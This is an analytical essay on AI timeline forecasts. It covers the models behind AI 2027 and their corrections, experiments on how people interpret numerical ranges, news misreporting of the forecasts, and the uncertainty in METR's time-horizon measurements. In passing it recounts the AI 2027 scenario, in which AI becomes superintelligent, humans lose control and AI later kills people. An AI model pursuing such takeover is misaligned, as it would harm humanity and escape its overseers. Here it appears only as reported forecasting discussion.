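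2027 was among the most likely years in every model, including the one with a median of 2032. An SC was very unlikely to arrive before 2025, so the probability was concentrated in the first few years, but a long tail of later dates made the median later than the peak.

When the team began the scenario's first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, according to the AI Futures Project. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument persuaded him. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that by publication nearly everyone on the team saw it as close to the most likely year. The date stayed the same, but its shift from a median to a mode later confused several newspapers.

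### One forecaster, several medians

In April 2025, Lifland's work on the time-horizon model contained at least three different dates for SC. A single run of the model with every parameter at its median gave January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon was quicker than the last, or September 2028 if doublings came at a steady pace. The simulation, which mixed these growth patterns and drew the other parameters at random, had a median of August 2027. Lifland's own all-things-considered median was 2030.

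FutureSearch's model also had an earlier median (January 2032) than its all-things-considered forecast (November 2033). Schwarz attributed the difference to the possibility that governments would intervene, or that leading AI companies would stumble or give superhuman coding a lower priority. The chart at the top of the timelines forecast nevertheless showed the model outputs, which gave 2027 a much higher probability than the forecasters themselves did.

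Adjusting for what a model leaves out can move dates earlier as well as later. In January 2026, Lifland's all-things-considered median was about a year and a half later than his model's for an automated coder, but about a year and a half earlier for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. He thought the model's date for an automated coder was too early, but he also thought its takeoff was too slow because it ignored the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

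### If the equations are wrong

In June 2025, a blogger writing as titotal published a long critique of the timelines models, raising a problem that affects any simulated range. A simulation feeds random inputs into fixed equations, so the spread of its results measures only uncertainty about the inputs. If the equations are little more than guesses, the range could be much too narrow.

Titotal focused on the curve for the time horizon. In the version that Lifland considered 45% likely, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. This endless series adds up to 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years whether it starts at 15 nanoseconds, 15 minutes or any other value.

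Titotal also showed that other curves fitted the same past data but gave very different forecasts. The model performed badly when titotal ran it backwards, implying that AI assistance had made research slower in earlier years than it would have been without AI.

The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, which gives the team's views as of December 2025. The poor backward fit came largely from a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder (SC), the model was supposed to have AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Fixing this alone made Lifland's median for SC nine months later. This fix, along with corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some of the team's own, moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

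Lifland kept his view of the curve's shape and said he should have given faster-than-exponential growth a probability above 45%. One of his arguments is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the measure compares AI with people. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. He also argues that long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to another. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore require less progress than doubling it from one minute to two.

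Lifland answers the nanosecond example by arguing that the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling time. That would delay the date when the horizon reaches infinity, as common sense suggests.

These arguments support some eventual acceleration, but they don't establish when it starts or why each doubling should take 10% less time. The team admitted that it had spent little time comparing functions. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his estimates implied, and they suggested that the chosen curve accelerated too early. The original simulation had used exactly 10% in every faster-than-exponential run, so its range included no uncertainty about that number.

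The team also argued more generally that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is already guessing how soon AI will do a lawyer's work. This is a good reason to build a model, but it doesn't mean the actual date has an 80% chance of falling within the model's 80% range.

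After the corrections, the median was November 2029. This was still well inside the old model's range of 2025 to 2039, but the probability of the scenario's own year or earlier had almost halved. The new median was also close to 2030, the all-things-considered median Lifland had given in April, when he pushed the date back partly in case the model contained mistakes. His allowance was about the right size for the errors that critics found, but it was a separate judgement that nobody could have derived from the simulation.

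### The December 2025 model

The team's next model covers the start date and the takeoff together, in three stages. The first stage, which ends with an automated coder, extends METR's time-horizon trend but allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI's help with research, and for doublings that become easier or harder. In the second stage, AI develops "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the final stage, AI does all the research itself, and the model simulates how far and how fast it can improve.

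Whether progress in the final stage accelerates depends on how quickly better taste gets more out of each experiment and how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the old takeoff model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model, with Lifland's median parameters, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. More computing power and better coding can still keep the takeoff going. The new median takeoff is slower than the old one, but the new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

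With median parameters, the new model put SC in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the faster-than-exponential version of the old time-horizon model. The team attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller boost from AI before SC arrives. It attributed about another year each to revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the inclusion of experiments that need their own computing power. The AI Futures Project said these improvements had changed its views more than the new evidence about AI had. That supports titotal's main point, since a range that reflects only uncertainty in the inputs can't account for changes to the equations.

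The new simulation does vary how much easier each doubling gets, through a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. At 0.9, each doubling requires 10% less progress than the one before. At 1 they are all equally hard, and above 1 they get harder. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this number. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months and AI gives no help with research, the total is:

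| Growth factor | Time for 16 doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8 years |
| 0.9 | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 years |
| 1.1 | 13.5 years |

Small changes in this parameter compound over so many doublings, and past data can hardly distinguish between them. In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, one of the researchers behind the measure warned that this parameter can move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The measurements are also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the leading models, ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. The April 2025 model used a starting value of 15 minutes with no uncertainty.

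*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model the team added that year, which has only three parameters and extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. With a simpler model, the forecaster has fewer numbers to guess but still has to choose a curve.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both used their judgement to widen the December model's ranges. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but raised the chances of both dramatic change within a year and no AGI by 2050. Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His 10th percentile was mid-2027. Counted from the end of 2025, his median wait was 6.5 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 59 years. The short end was about a quarter of the median, a ratio similar to the one in the takeoff forecast, while the long end was nine times the median.

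## Experiments on how people read numerical ranges

The distributions that Kokotajlo and Lifland published are lopsided, with a long tail of slow takeoffs. Someone who reads only the sentence in *AI 2027* sees a central guess and two endpoints, and has to imagine the rest of the distribution. Psychologists have run many experiments on what people imagine when they see a range, mostly using weather and climate forecasts, official statistics and health risks. None of the experiments described here used a forecast about AI or a range expressed as a multiple, so applying them to a factor of five takes some inference.

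### What people picture inside a range

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how likely people think each value in a range is, and the answers varied a great deal. According to a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most people who saw only the two ends of the range thought either that every value was equally likely or that the values followed a bell curve. Some pictured a U shape, with values near the ends the most likely.

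These pictures lead to very different beliefs about a takeoff of 2.4 to 60 months. The flat one gives a 17% chance that the takeoff finishes within a year, while the stated median implies 50%. It also gives about a 63% chance that the takeoff lasts more than two years, compared with 24% under a lognormal curve that treats the range as a 90% interval. Someone with a U-shaped picture would expect a takeoff of either a few months or several years, and would think one of about a year unlikely.

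When the studies gave a best estimate along with the range, more people pictured a bell curve. *AI 2027* gives a best estimate, so its readers should be less likely to picture a flat distribution. But an ordinary bell curve centred on twelve months and wide enough to include a five-year takeoff would also include negative durations.

Being good with numbers doesn't reliably help people interpret a range. Dieckmann and colleagues found that more numerate people were more likely to picture a bell curve. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, highly numerate participants made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to see every value in the range as equally likely.

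In two later studies, reported in *Seeing what you want to see* (2017), Dieckmann and colleagues found that people's motivations and worldviews also influenced where in an ambiguous range they thought the probability lay. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and reasoning ability, but it shrank when they made the correct interpretation clear. If the same happens with AI forecasts, a reader who thinks the technology is overhyped will place most of the probability near five years and a frightened reader will place it near ten weeks, and both readings will be consistent with the range.

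Readers may also focus on a value because it is frightening. The 2019 review describes an early experiment by Johnson and Slovic, who told members of the American public that a chemical in drinking water would most likely cause cancer in one person in a million, but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct.

### How people treat the ends

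In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how the way a range is drawn affects what people see in it. They used temperature forecasts from 22 climate models, as well as artificial sets of forecasts that were evenly spread, bell-shaped, or split into two clusters. Some of their 480 American participants saw a median line inside a shaded band that covered 95% of the forecasts, sometimes with a second band for the middle 50%. Others saw separate lines for all 22 forecasts, or for a representative nine.

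People who saw bands were more likely to think the forecasts followed a bell curve when they didn't. Oddly, they were also worse at recognising a bell curve when there was one. Part of the advantage of separate lines may come from the test, since one question's answer options were also drawn as lines.

Participants then chose which of two dots marked the realistic upper limit, one at or above the highest forecast and the other slightly below it. Those who saw bands chose the lower dot much more often, which suggests that they took the edge of the band as the limit of what was plausible. In a second experiment, with 900 participants, Zou and colleagues drew the outlying forecasts as faint lines, and people again tended to choose lower limits. Trouble seeing the lines can't explain this, because only 2% said they couldn't see the faintest ones, while 24% chose the lower limit.

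People also use the ends of a range to judge the forecast once they know the outcome. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews experiments in which people learned the outcome and rated how accurate the forecast had been. They typically counted any outcome inside the range or exactly on its boundary as correctly predicted, and their ratings dropped sharply just outside it, whatever the range's stated confidence level. By that standard, *AI 2027*'s forecast would count as correct if takeoff lasted 59 months and wrong if it lasted 61, although the forecasters presumably thought the two about equally likely.

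### Ranges that people mistake for something else

Some people don't realise that a range expresses uncertainty. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2020), Joslyn and Savelli call this the "deterministic construal error". In their example, a weather forecast gives an upper and lower boundary for a single temperature, such as the overnight low, and some users read the boundaries as definite forecasts of the day's high and low.

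A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly misread the factor of five to mean that some companies will take ten weeks and others five years, or that progress will speed up and slow down. Nobody has tested whether readers do this.

In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners looked at forecasts of care demand and staff absence, with a band around the central line to show uncertainty. They could reliably pick out the days that needed action. But when asked about uncertainty, they tended to confuse the width of the band with the forecast's peaks and troughs, even after reading a short note on how to interpret the band. Earlier studies found that people could understand such bands without explanation, so the result may depend on the design of the chart or the task.

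Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, tested the effect of including a margin of error in two randomised trials, one in the United States and one in Norway. Participants read a summary of a real study of whether wearing glasses protects against COVID-19, then chose the statement that best matched what they had read. Half the versions of the summary included a margin of error. For those versions, the correct statement was that glasses may reduce the chance of infection a little but might increase it a little.

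Of the 504 people who saw the margin of error, 138 (27%) chose this statement. Scores on a short numeracy test made no clear difference. The 491 people who saw no margin had no information about the range of possible effects, so they should have answered "Don't know", but only 23 did. Nearly everyone else chose a statement about how large the effect might be. If readers of a news story behave the same way, few of those who see only the median will notice that the range is missing.

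### Experts make mistakes too

*Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (Belia and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment with 473 researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience or medical journals. On a website, they saw two averages with error bars and moved one until they judged the difference to be just statistically significant. Their answers suggested that many had severe misconceptions. They often failed to distinguish bars showing a 95% confidence interval from bars showing one standard error, which are about half as long and correspond to a level of about 68%. An unlabelled error bar, like an unlabelled factor of five, can stand for very different levels.

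In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) presented six statements about a confidence interval, all of which they considered false, to 120 researchers and 442 students. First-year students with no training in statistics accepted an average of 3.51 of the six, and the researchers accepted an average of 3.45.

Critics who reanalysed the data argued that some of the statements are defensible and that the survey's design may have produced the apparent errors. The dispute is partly about whether a 95% interval, once calculated, has a 95% chance of containing the true value, which strict frequentists deny. *Confidence as Forecast* (2026) proposes getting around this by treating the 95% as a forecast that the interval contains the true value. A statistician can revise that forecast after seeing the interval. For example, if the interval runs from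 minus infinity to infinity, the forecast should rise to 100%.

That dispute matters less for *AI 2027*, whose range expresses a belief about one outcome. Another mistake is more directly relevant to it. In *Econometrics and decision making*, Soyer and Hogarth (2010) asked 257 academic economists to interpret a regression, a statistical method that fits a line through scattered data. In the version they describe in most detail, each extra unit of X raised Y by about 1 on average. The 95% confidence interval for that average effect was 0.936 to 1.067, but individual results were scattered widely around the line.

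The economists had to estimate the chance that a person with an X of 1 would have a Y above 0.936. The correct answer was 51%, but 60% of them said it was over 80%. They had treated a narrow range for the average effect as the range of outcomes for one person. When Soyer and Hogarth gave another group data with much more scatter, the answers hardly changed. Senior economists did no better than junior ones, but statisticians, financial economists and econometricians were right more often than the rest.

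Adding a chart of the data to the usual statistics helped, but about half the economists still ignored the scatter. Those who got only the chart were much more accurate and finished faster, though most complained they didn't have enough information. Only 9% of the 3,013 economists invited completed the survey, and Soyer and Hogarth say they don't know whether this biased the results. The final version appeared two years later as *The Illusion of Predictability* (2012).

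Readers of AI forecasts can easily make the same mistake. Researchers can know the average growth of METR's time horizon over several years fairly well and still be very uncertain about the date of any one milestone. Someone who sees a narrow band around a trend line may conclude that the range for the milestone's date is equally narrow.

### Why a wide range loses to a narrow one

The best-known experiment on the appeal of narrow ranges comes from *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995). In one study, participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, one of 140 to 150 and one of 50 to 300. The researchers told them the true number was 159. Only the wider range contained it, but 90% of participants thought the narrower one was the better estimate.

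Yaniv and Foster explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They measure accuracy by dividing the distance between the true value and the middle of the range by the width of the range, so a lower score is more accurate. The narrow estimate was off by 14 with a width of 10, which gives 1.4. The wide one was off by 16 with a width of 250, which gives 0.06. By this measure the wide range was far more accurate, but it was so uninformative that people preferred the narrow range, which only just missed the true value.

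*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997) adds that forecasters are rewarded for informativeness and accuracy at different times. An audience can tell at once whether a forecast is informative, but has to wait for the outcome to find out whether it was accurate. For superhuman AI, that wait could be years or decades. A forecaster who says "about a year" immediately gets credit for being clear, while one who says "ten weeks to five years" may wait a long time to be proved right.

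This may explain why someone would repeat the median and drop the range, but that is an inference. Yaniv and Foster's participants compared ranges after learning the answer. They did not choose between a median alone and the same median with a range, or have to pass either one on to someone else.

Teigen's review suggests that the preference also depends on how people frame the question to themselves. In one of his early experiments, people found a precise estimate more believable than a wide range that contained it, but they also chose the precise estimate when asked which of the two they were more sceptical about. In studies of climate projections, most people said that a wide range conveyed more uncertainty and was less informative, but also that it was more certain to be correct. So readers may well understand that a wide range is more likely to be correct and still prefer a narrower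 estimate.

Lack of time may be another, simpler explanation. Zou and colleagues interviewed three experts who work with several forecasts at once, and one of them said that people short of time look at one scenario and skip the rest. *AI 2027* tells one detailed story, month by month, and gives the range in a note.

### "Plausible" and "up to"

The wording around a range could also affect how people read it. In experiments that Teigen describes, people read that a set of batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, then completed sentences about how long such a battery would last. Most said that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and "can" last 3.5. For a "likely" duration they gave the middle value, 2.5 hours. For a "possible" one they gave the top of the range, even when only 5 to 10% of the batteries had lasted that long. Teigen concludes that people use "can" to mean "up to" or "at most".

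The effect persisted when researchers showed people a graph of the whole distribution or told them in numbers what the words were supposed to mean. It also conflicts with the results of experiments in which people translate words directly into probabilities, where they put "entirely possible" at around 50%. The same phrase can therefore mean an even chance in one context and a rare extreme in another.

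Researchers have done much less work on "plausible". It does not appear on the standard scales of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, NATO or the European Food Safety Authority, which assign probabilities to terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely". It is also not among the seven phrases that Wintle and colleagues tested in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). Readers' interpretations of those seven closely matched the official American intelligence guidelines only for "roughly even chance", and matched them less well for "likely" and "unlikely".

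If "plausible" works like "possible", the phrase "plausible that this happens up to ~5x slower or faster" draws readers' attention to the two extremes but gives little indication of how likely they are. The words "up to" would strengthen this effect. Teigen notes that when a speaker gives only one limit, such as "at least 1.5 degrees", listeners expect a value fairly close to it, because a speaker who had a much larger number in mind would have given a higher limit. By the same logic, "up to ~5x" suggests that the forecasters had cases close to 5x in mind.

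This mechanism does not explain why people drop the range. If anything, it would lead them to ignore the median and report that the takeoff "could" take ten weeks. The sentence gives readers both a median and two extremes, and no experiment has shown which they are more likely to remember.

Wording can also change decisions without changing the probability. In another experiment in Teigen's review, people advised a migraine patient on whether to try a controversial treatment. Nearly all of them recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Both phrases suggest a chance of about 30 to 35%. When people read a number instead of a phrase, 58% recommended the treatment. Like "some possibility", "plausible" draws attention to what might happen. "We can't rule out a takeoff five times slower or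 faster" would describe the same range more guardedly.

### Evidence that ranges help

Ranges can help people even though they sometimes misread them. Savelli and Joslyn ran three experiments with temperature forecasts in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users*. Some participants got a single number, while others also got upper and lower boundaries and the probability that the temperature would fall between them. Those who got the range were better at identifying unreliable forecasts and more decisive about taking precautions.

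People given a range also expected a narrower range of outcomes than people given a single number, who had evidently supplied their own range and made it wider than the real one. Readers who hear only that superhuman AI might take "about a year" to arrive once machines can do a research engineer's job may do the same. But the finding may not carry over from weather forecasts, because people have years of experience of how far those miss and no such experience of AI takeoffs.

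Stating the uncertainty can also increase trust. Teigen reports Joslyn and LeClerc's finding that people trusted weather forecasts and climate projections more when these gave a range instead of a single number. Other researchers found that people trusted climate projections with the whole range more than those with only the worst case.

Some of the data journalists who took part in *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026) worried that sceptical readers would take uncertainty as a sign of unreliable information. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In one of their experiments, people read a short text about British unemployment. Some versions gave the figure as 1,484,000 with no uncertainty, and others added a range or a verbal warning, in three strengths.

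| Uncertainty | Range | Distance from the central figure | Verbal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,448,500 to 1,519,500 | 2.4% | "slightly higher or lower" |
| Medium | 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 | 4.8% | "somewhat higher or lower" |
| High | 1,342,000 to 1,626,000 | 9.6% | "a lot higher or lower" |

According to the University of Cambridge, where the researchers worked, the series of experiments, one of which ran on the BBC News website, showed that numerical ranges helped people grasp the uncertainty while maintaining their trust in the figures and their sources. Later work largely supports this. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, concludes that verbal warnings may cause more distrust than ranges, although the effects are fairly small. But in Holst and colleagues' Norwegian trial, adding a margin of error to a verbal description of the uncertainty made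 people trust the information less.

The unemployment ranges were also very narrow compared with those in *AI 2027*. The widest extended less than 10% from the central figure, whereas the *AI 2027* takeoff range extends 80% below its median and 400% above it. The 2025 review reports that people may receive narrow ranges better than wide ones, so a range as wide as the takeoff one could reduce trust more than these experiments suggest.

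### What changes when the event has never happened

Researchers can usually score an answer as right or wrong because they know the distribution behind the range. Zou and colleagues generated some of their distributions themselves, and Soyer and Hogarth specified the scatter in their data. No one knows the distribution for an AI takeoff, so if one reader pictures a flat range and another a peaked one, an experimenter could establish which reader is closer to the forecasters' beliefs, but not which is closer to the truth.

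Familiarity also matters, because a person who ignores a weather forecast's range and gets soaked can adjust the next day. Teigen reports that people often treat confidence as a sign of expertise, but that this backfires once they can see how accurate the speaker has been. People get no such feedback on a forecast of a single unprecedented event until it is too late to use it. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether people who make better decisions with temperature ranges would also make better decisions about AI with a range of ten weeks to five years.

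People probably also have stronger opinions about AI than about tomorrow's temperature. *Engaging with uncertainty when engagement is uncertain*, a paper from July 2026, notes that people accept numerical uncertainty more readily than vague statements, but that this depends on what they already believe. Many readers of *AI 2027* already had a view on whether superhuman AI was close. The studies of worldviews suggest that a wide range with no stated confidence level would make it easy for them to keep that view.

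### Formats that work better

The most obvious improvement is to state the probability that the range covers, but people sometimes misinterpret it. Teigen reports that less numerate people tend to associate a narrow range with a high probability, even though narrowing the range of any one forecast lowers its probability. For example, if *AI 2027*'s range has a 90% chance of being right, the same lognormal forecast gives a 50% chance of a takeoff of between about 6 and 23 months. Someone who saw only the 50% range might think it came from a more confident forecaster.

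Giving several points of the distribution, called quantiles, avoids this problem. Another option is a frequency display, which replaces probabilities with a set of equally likely cases. The table shows one forecast in three formats, assuming a lognormal curve and a 90% level.

| Format | Forecast for the length of the takeoff |
|---|---|
| Range with a stated level | Median 12 months, with a 90% chance of 2.4 to 60 months |
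| Quantiles | 5% chance of less than 2.4 months, 25% of less than 6, 50% of less than 12, 75% of less than 23, 95% of less than 60 |
| Frequency display | Ten equally likely takeoffs, lasting 2.4, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 17, 23, 33 and 60 months |

The frequency display shows the lopsided shape without statistical terms. Half the takeoffs finish within a year, and the slower half spread over the next four. A "quantile dotplot" does the same in a chart by drawing each case as a dot. Zou and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which such charts helped people make decisions about catching buses.

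Weather and climate forecasters can also show the individual runs of their models. In *Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions*, people who saw the individual runs made the least biased estimates of probability, while those who saw summary charts substantially overestimated it. This agrees with Zou and colleagues' first experiment, although their participants recognised evenly spread and two-cluster sets better from 22 lines than from nine. The AI Futures Project could show its simulations individually too, but they would still share any mistakes in the model's equations.

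*Making sense of uncertainty* (Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues, 2012) compared numerical ranges with verbal labels that called the uncertainty high or low. The labels drew attention to uncertainty that people might otherwise have overlooked, but some participants gave them so much weight that they made choices inconsistent with their own values. Participants given numerical ranges were better at answering questions about specific outcomes. For forecasters who want to use both numbers and words, Teigen relays other researchers' recommendation to put the number first, as in "a 90% chance (very likely)".

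## How the ranges were reported in public

The experiments tested how people interpret a range they are shown, but most people hear about a forecast second-hand, after a reporter or commentator has decided how much of it to pass on. Three recent cases show how the coverage compared with the original figures: the news stories of January 2026 about *AI 2027*, METR's measurements of AI time horizons, and METR's estimate in November 2026 of how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

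These cases weren't selected at random, so they can't show how often stories leave out the range. The first became known because the forecasters complained, and the other two concern an organisation whose work gets unusual attention. To measure how often it happens, researchers would need to take a random sample of stories about forecasts with published ranges and count how many included the range. They would need to count AI-written summaries separately.

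### The January 2026 stories about AI 2027

After the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, several newspapers ran stories about the team's change of mind. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The *Daily Mirror* wrote in its headline that an expert had revealed "exactly how long is left". The AI Futures Project responded with a post that sorts the mistakes in the coverage into three kinds.

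Some stories wrongly implied that the authors had been confident that AI would reach a milestone such as AGI in 2027. Others compared the 2027 in the title, which had been the team's most likely year (the mode), with a new central estimate, the date the new model gives with every parameter at its median. (The *Washington Post* also used new medians that Kokotajlo had given in a tweet.) The model's website opened with dates based on Lifland's parameters, which several outlets reported as Kokotajlo's view.

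| Outlet | Implied confidence in 2027 | Compared old mode with new central estimate | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guardian* | yes | yes | yes |
| *Daily Mirror* | yes | yes | yes |
| *Independent* | | yes | yes |
| *Washington Post* | | yes | yes |
| *Inc* | yes | | |

This tally is the forecasters' own, and they had an interest in looking consistent. But the post also lists the medians both men have given for AGI, which show how much the second mistake matters. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Anyone who started from the 2027 in the title would have calculated a shift of three and a half years. A reader who confused the two men could make a larger error, because Lifland's new median was January 2035. If they took 2027 as Kokotajlo's old forecast and 2035 as his new one,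 they would think his median had moved by seven and a half years, three times the real change.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they compared two dates and left out the ranges, which readers need to judge whether the move was large. In April 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Over the next nine months, his median for AGI moved by about three and a half years, a small change given how uncertain he was.

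How a revised forecast looks also depends on which earlier forecast it is compared with. Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied a median of roughly 2070. His median was about 2050 by early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. A reporter with the whole list could have written that he brought his forecast forward by more than 40 years and then pushed it back by three or four.

*Inc*'s headline, "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", contained a further mistake that the project didn't mention. In the scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 but doesn't kill people until 2030, as Lifland recounted on AXRP.

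The dispute didn't involve the factor of five. The AI Futures Project considers the length of the takeoff at least as important to forecast as its date, but its reply discussed only dates because the articles did. Reporters were writing about dates rather than the takeoff's length, so they didn't separate the takeoff's median from its range.

### The year in the title

The forecasters had made these mistakes more likely by putting a single year in the title and telling one detailed story about it. They concede that the comparison between mode and median was tricky to get right, because they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They also heard from readers besides the journalists who had trouble following what had changed.

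On AXRP, Lifland defended telling a concrete story. He said that people who discuss an AI takeover often list things that could happen without working out what they would look like. A detailed scenario gives others something definite to dispute or build on, and helps those who agree with it decide what to work on. It also feels more real than an abstract argument, so more people read to the end. He accepts that a vaguer forecast is more likely to be right. The team wrote two endings partly because it worried that a single one would make it look more confident than it was. But AI takes off in 2027 in both, so the second ending doesn't show the team's uncertainty about the dates.

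A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time also tends to move too fast. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website that gives only its writer's views, explains why under the heading "Mode ≠ Median". The writer compares the scenario to a plan for a building project. Each step in the plan may be the most likely one, but the project still overruns because something goes wrong. A war, a tariff on chips or a new law could slow AI down by more than a lucky breakthrough could speed it up.

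Lifland illustrates this point with a disruptive event that has only a 3% chance of happening in any given month. In each month, the most likely outcome is that it doesn't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52%. Writers who always choose the most likely outcome for each month will leave the event out and describe a calmer world than they expect. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more such events, although each would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

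According to the MIRI essay, the scenario is a modal story in which humans lose control at the end of 2027, whereas a median story would probably put this at around 2030 or 2031. The essay's writer, whose own most likely year was 2028, predicted that people would later think the scenario too fast, and wished it had warned of this somewhere more visible than a footnote. The headlines about a delay appeared nine months after the scenario came out, before 2027 had begun.

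Other critics objected to the title. If the authors' medians were right, 2027 would probably pass without a superhuman coder, and the warning would lose its credibility shortly before people needed it. A reasonable answer is that anyone who prepares for the median date will be too late half the time, so a warning should draw attention to earlier dates as well. But that justifies publicising 2027 alongside the median, which was much harder to find.

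The project has since added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and set the model's website to open with Kokotajlo's parameters. The second change will probably do more good, because written explanations didn't prevent the earlier errors. Four outlets got it wrong even though the website had always explained, at the top left, that the dates on display used Lifland's parameters. The authors' note about the meaning of the title had also been online since November 2025, two months before the stories appeared.

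### METR's time horizons

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, has a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is about eleven times the bottom, even though the central estimate is given to the minute. One of the researchers who developed the measure wrote that he couldn't tell whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

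To measure an AI's time horizon, METR gives it tasks that take skilled humans from a few seconds to many hours. It fits a curve to show how the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which that rate crosses 50%. The interval comes from bootstrapping. METR's software draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all, and recalculates the horizon. After many such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Opus 4.5, about one draw in 40 gave a horizon shorter than 1 hour 49 minutes.

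The interval therefore reflects how much the estimated horizon depends on which tasks METR happened to include. This dependence grows sharply when a model fails very few of them. Suppose a model solves all but the three hardest tasks in a set of 200. A random draw leaves out any particular task about 37% of the time, so it leaves out all three about 5% of the time (0.37³). In those draws the model never fails, so the data don't limit how high the curve can put its horizon. A 95% interval cuts off only the top 2.5% of results, so this one would have no upper limit. If the model had failed twelve tasks, a draw would leave out all of them only about six times in a million.

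METR's error bars used to extend by a factor of about two each way. For Opus 4.5, they extend by a factor of 2.7 below the estimate and 4.2 above it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. The interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper end is five and a half times the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the model having nearly exhausted the test.

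In January 2026 she had predicted the longest horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. All three numbers fall inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so the measurement could not rule out that the model was already above her 80th percentile or well below her 20th.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes how this figure reached the public. It was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which was only two months older, and Lee thinks it did a lot to create the impression that progress was speeding up. He found the interval by hovering over the model's dot on METR's website. The top of the interval was more than twice the roughly 30 hours that people needed for the hardest tasks in METR's set. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing a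 single task might have changed the estimate to something like eight hours or 20.

Opus 4.6 is clearly better than the other Claude model even though their intervals overlap, but nobody can say by how much. Every model attempts the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would make all of them look better. As METR's note explains, comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

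### What the time-horizon interval leaves out

Resampling tasks from the same set can't reveal problems with the whole set or with how METR measures the time people take on a task. A pseudonymous blogger estimates the effects of some of these problems in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), and METR's note lists others.

| What the interval leaves out | Possible effect |
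|---|---|
| Uncertainty about how long each task takes people | Makes the interval 14% wider |
| An error in the same direction across all tasks, as large as the usual difference between people | Moves horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down |
| People's failed attempts, which METR ignores | Raises horizons by 28 to 47% |
| A different kind of task, such as using a computer by looking at the screen | Lowers horizons by a factor of 40 to 100 |

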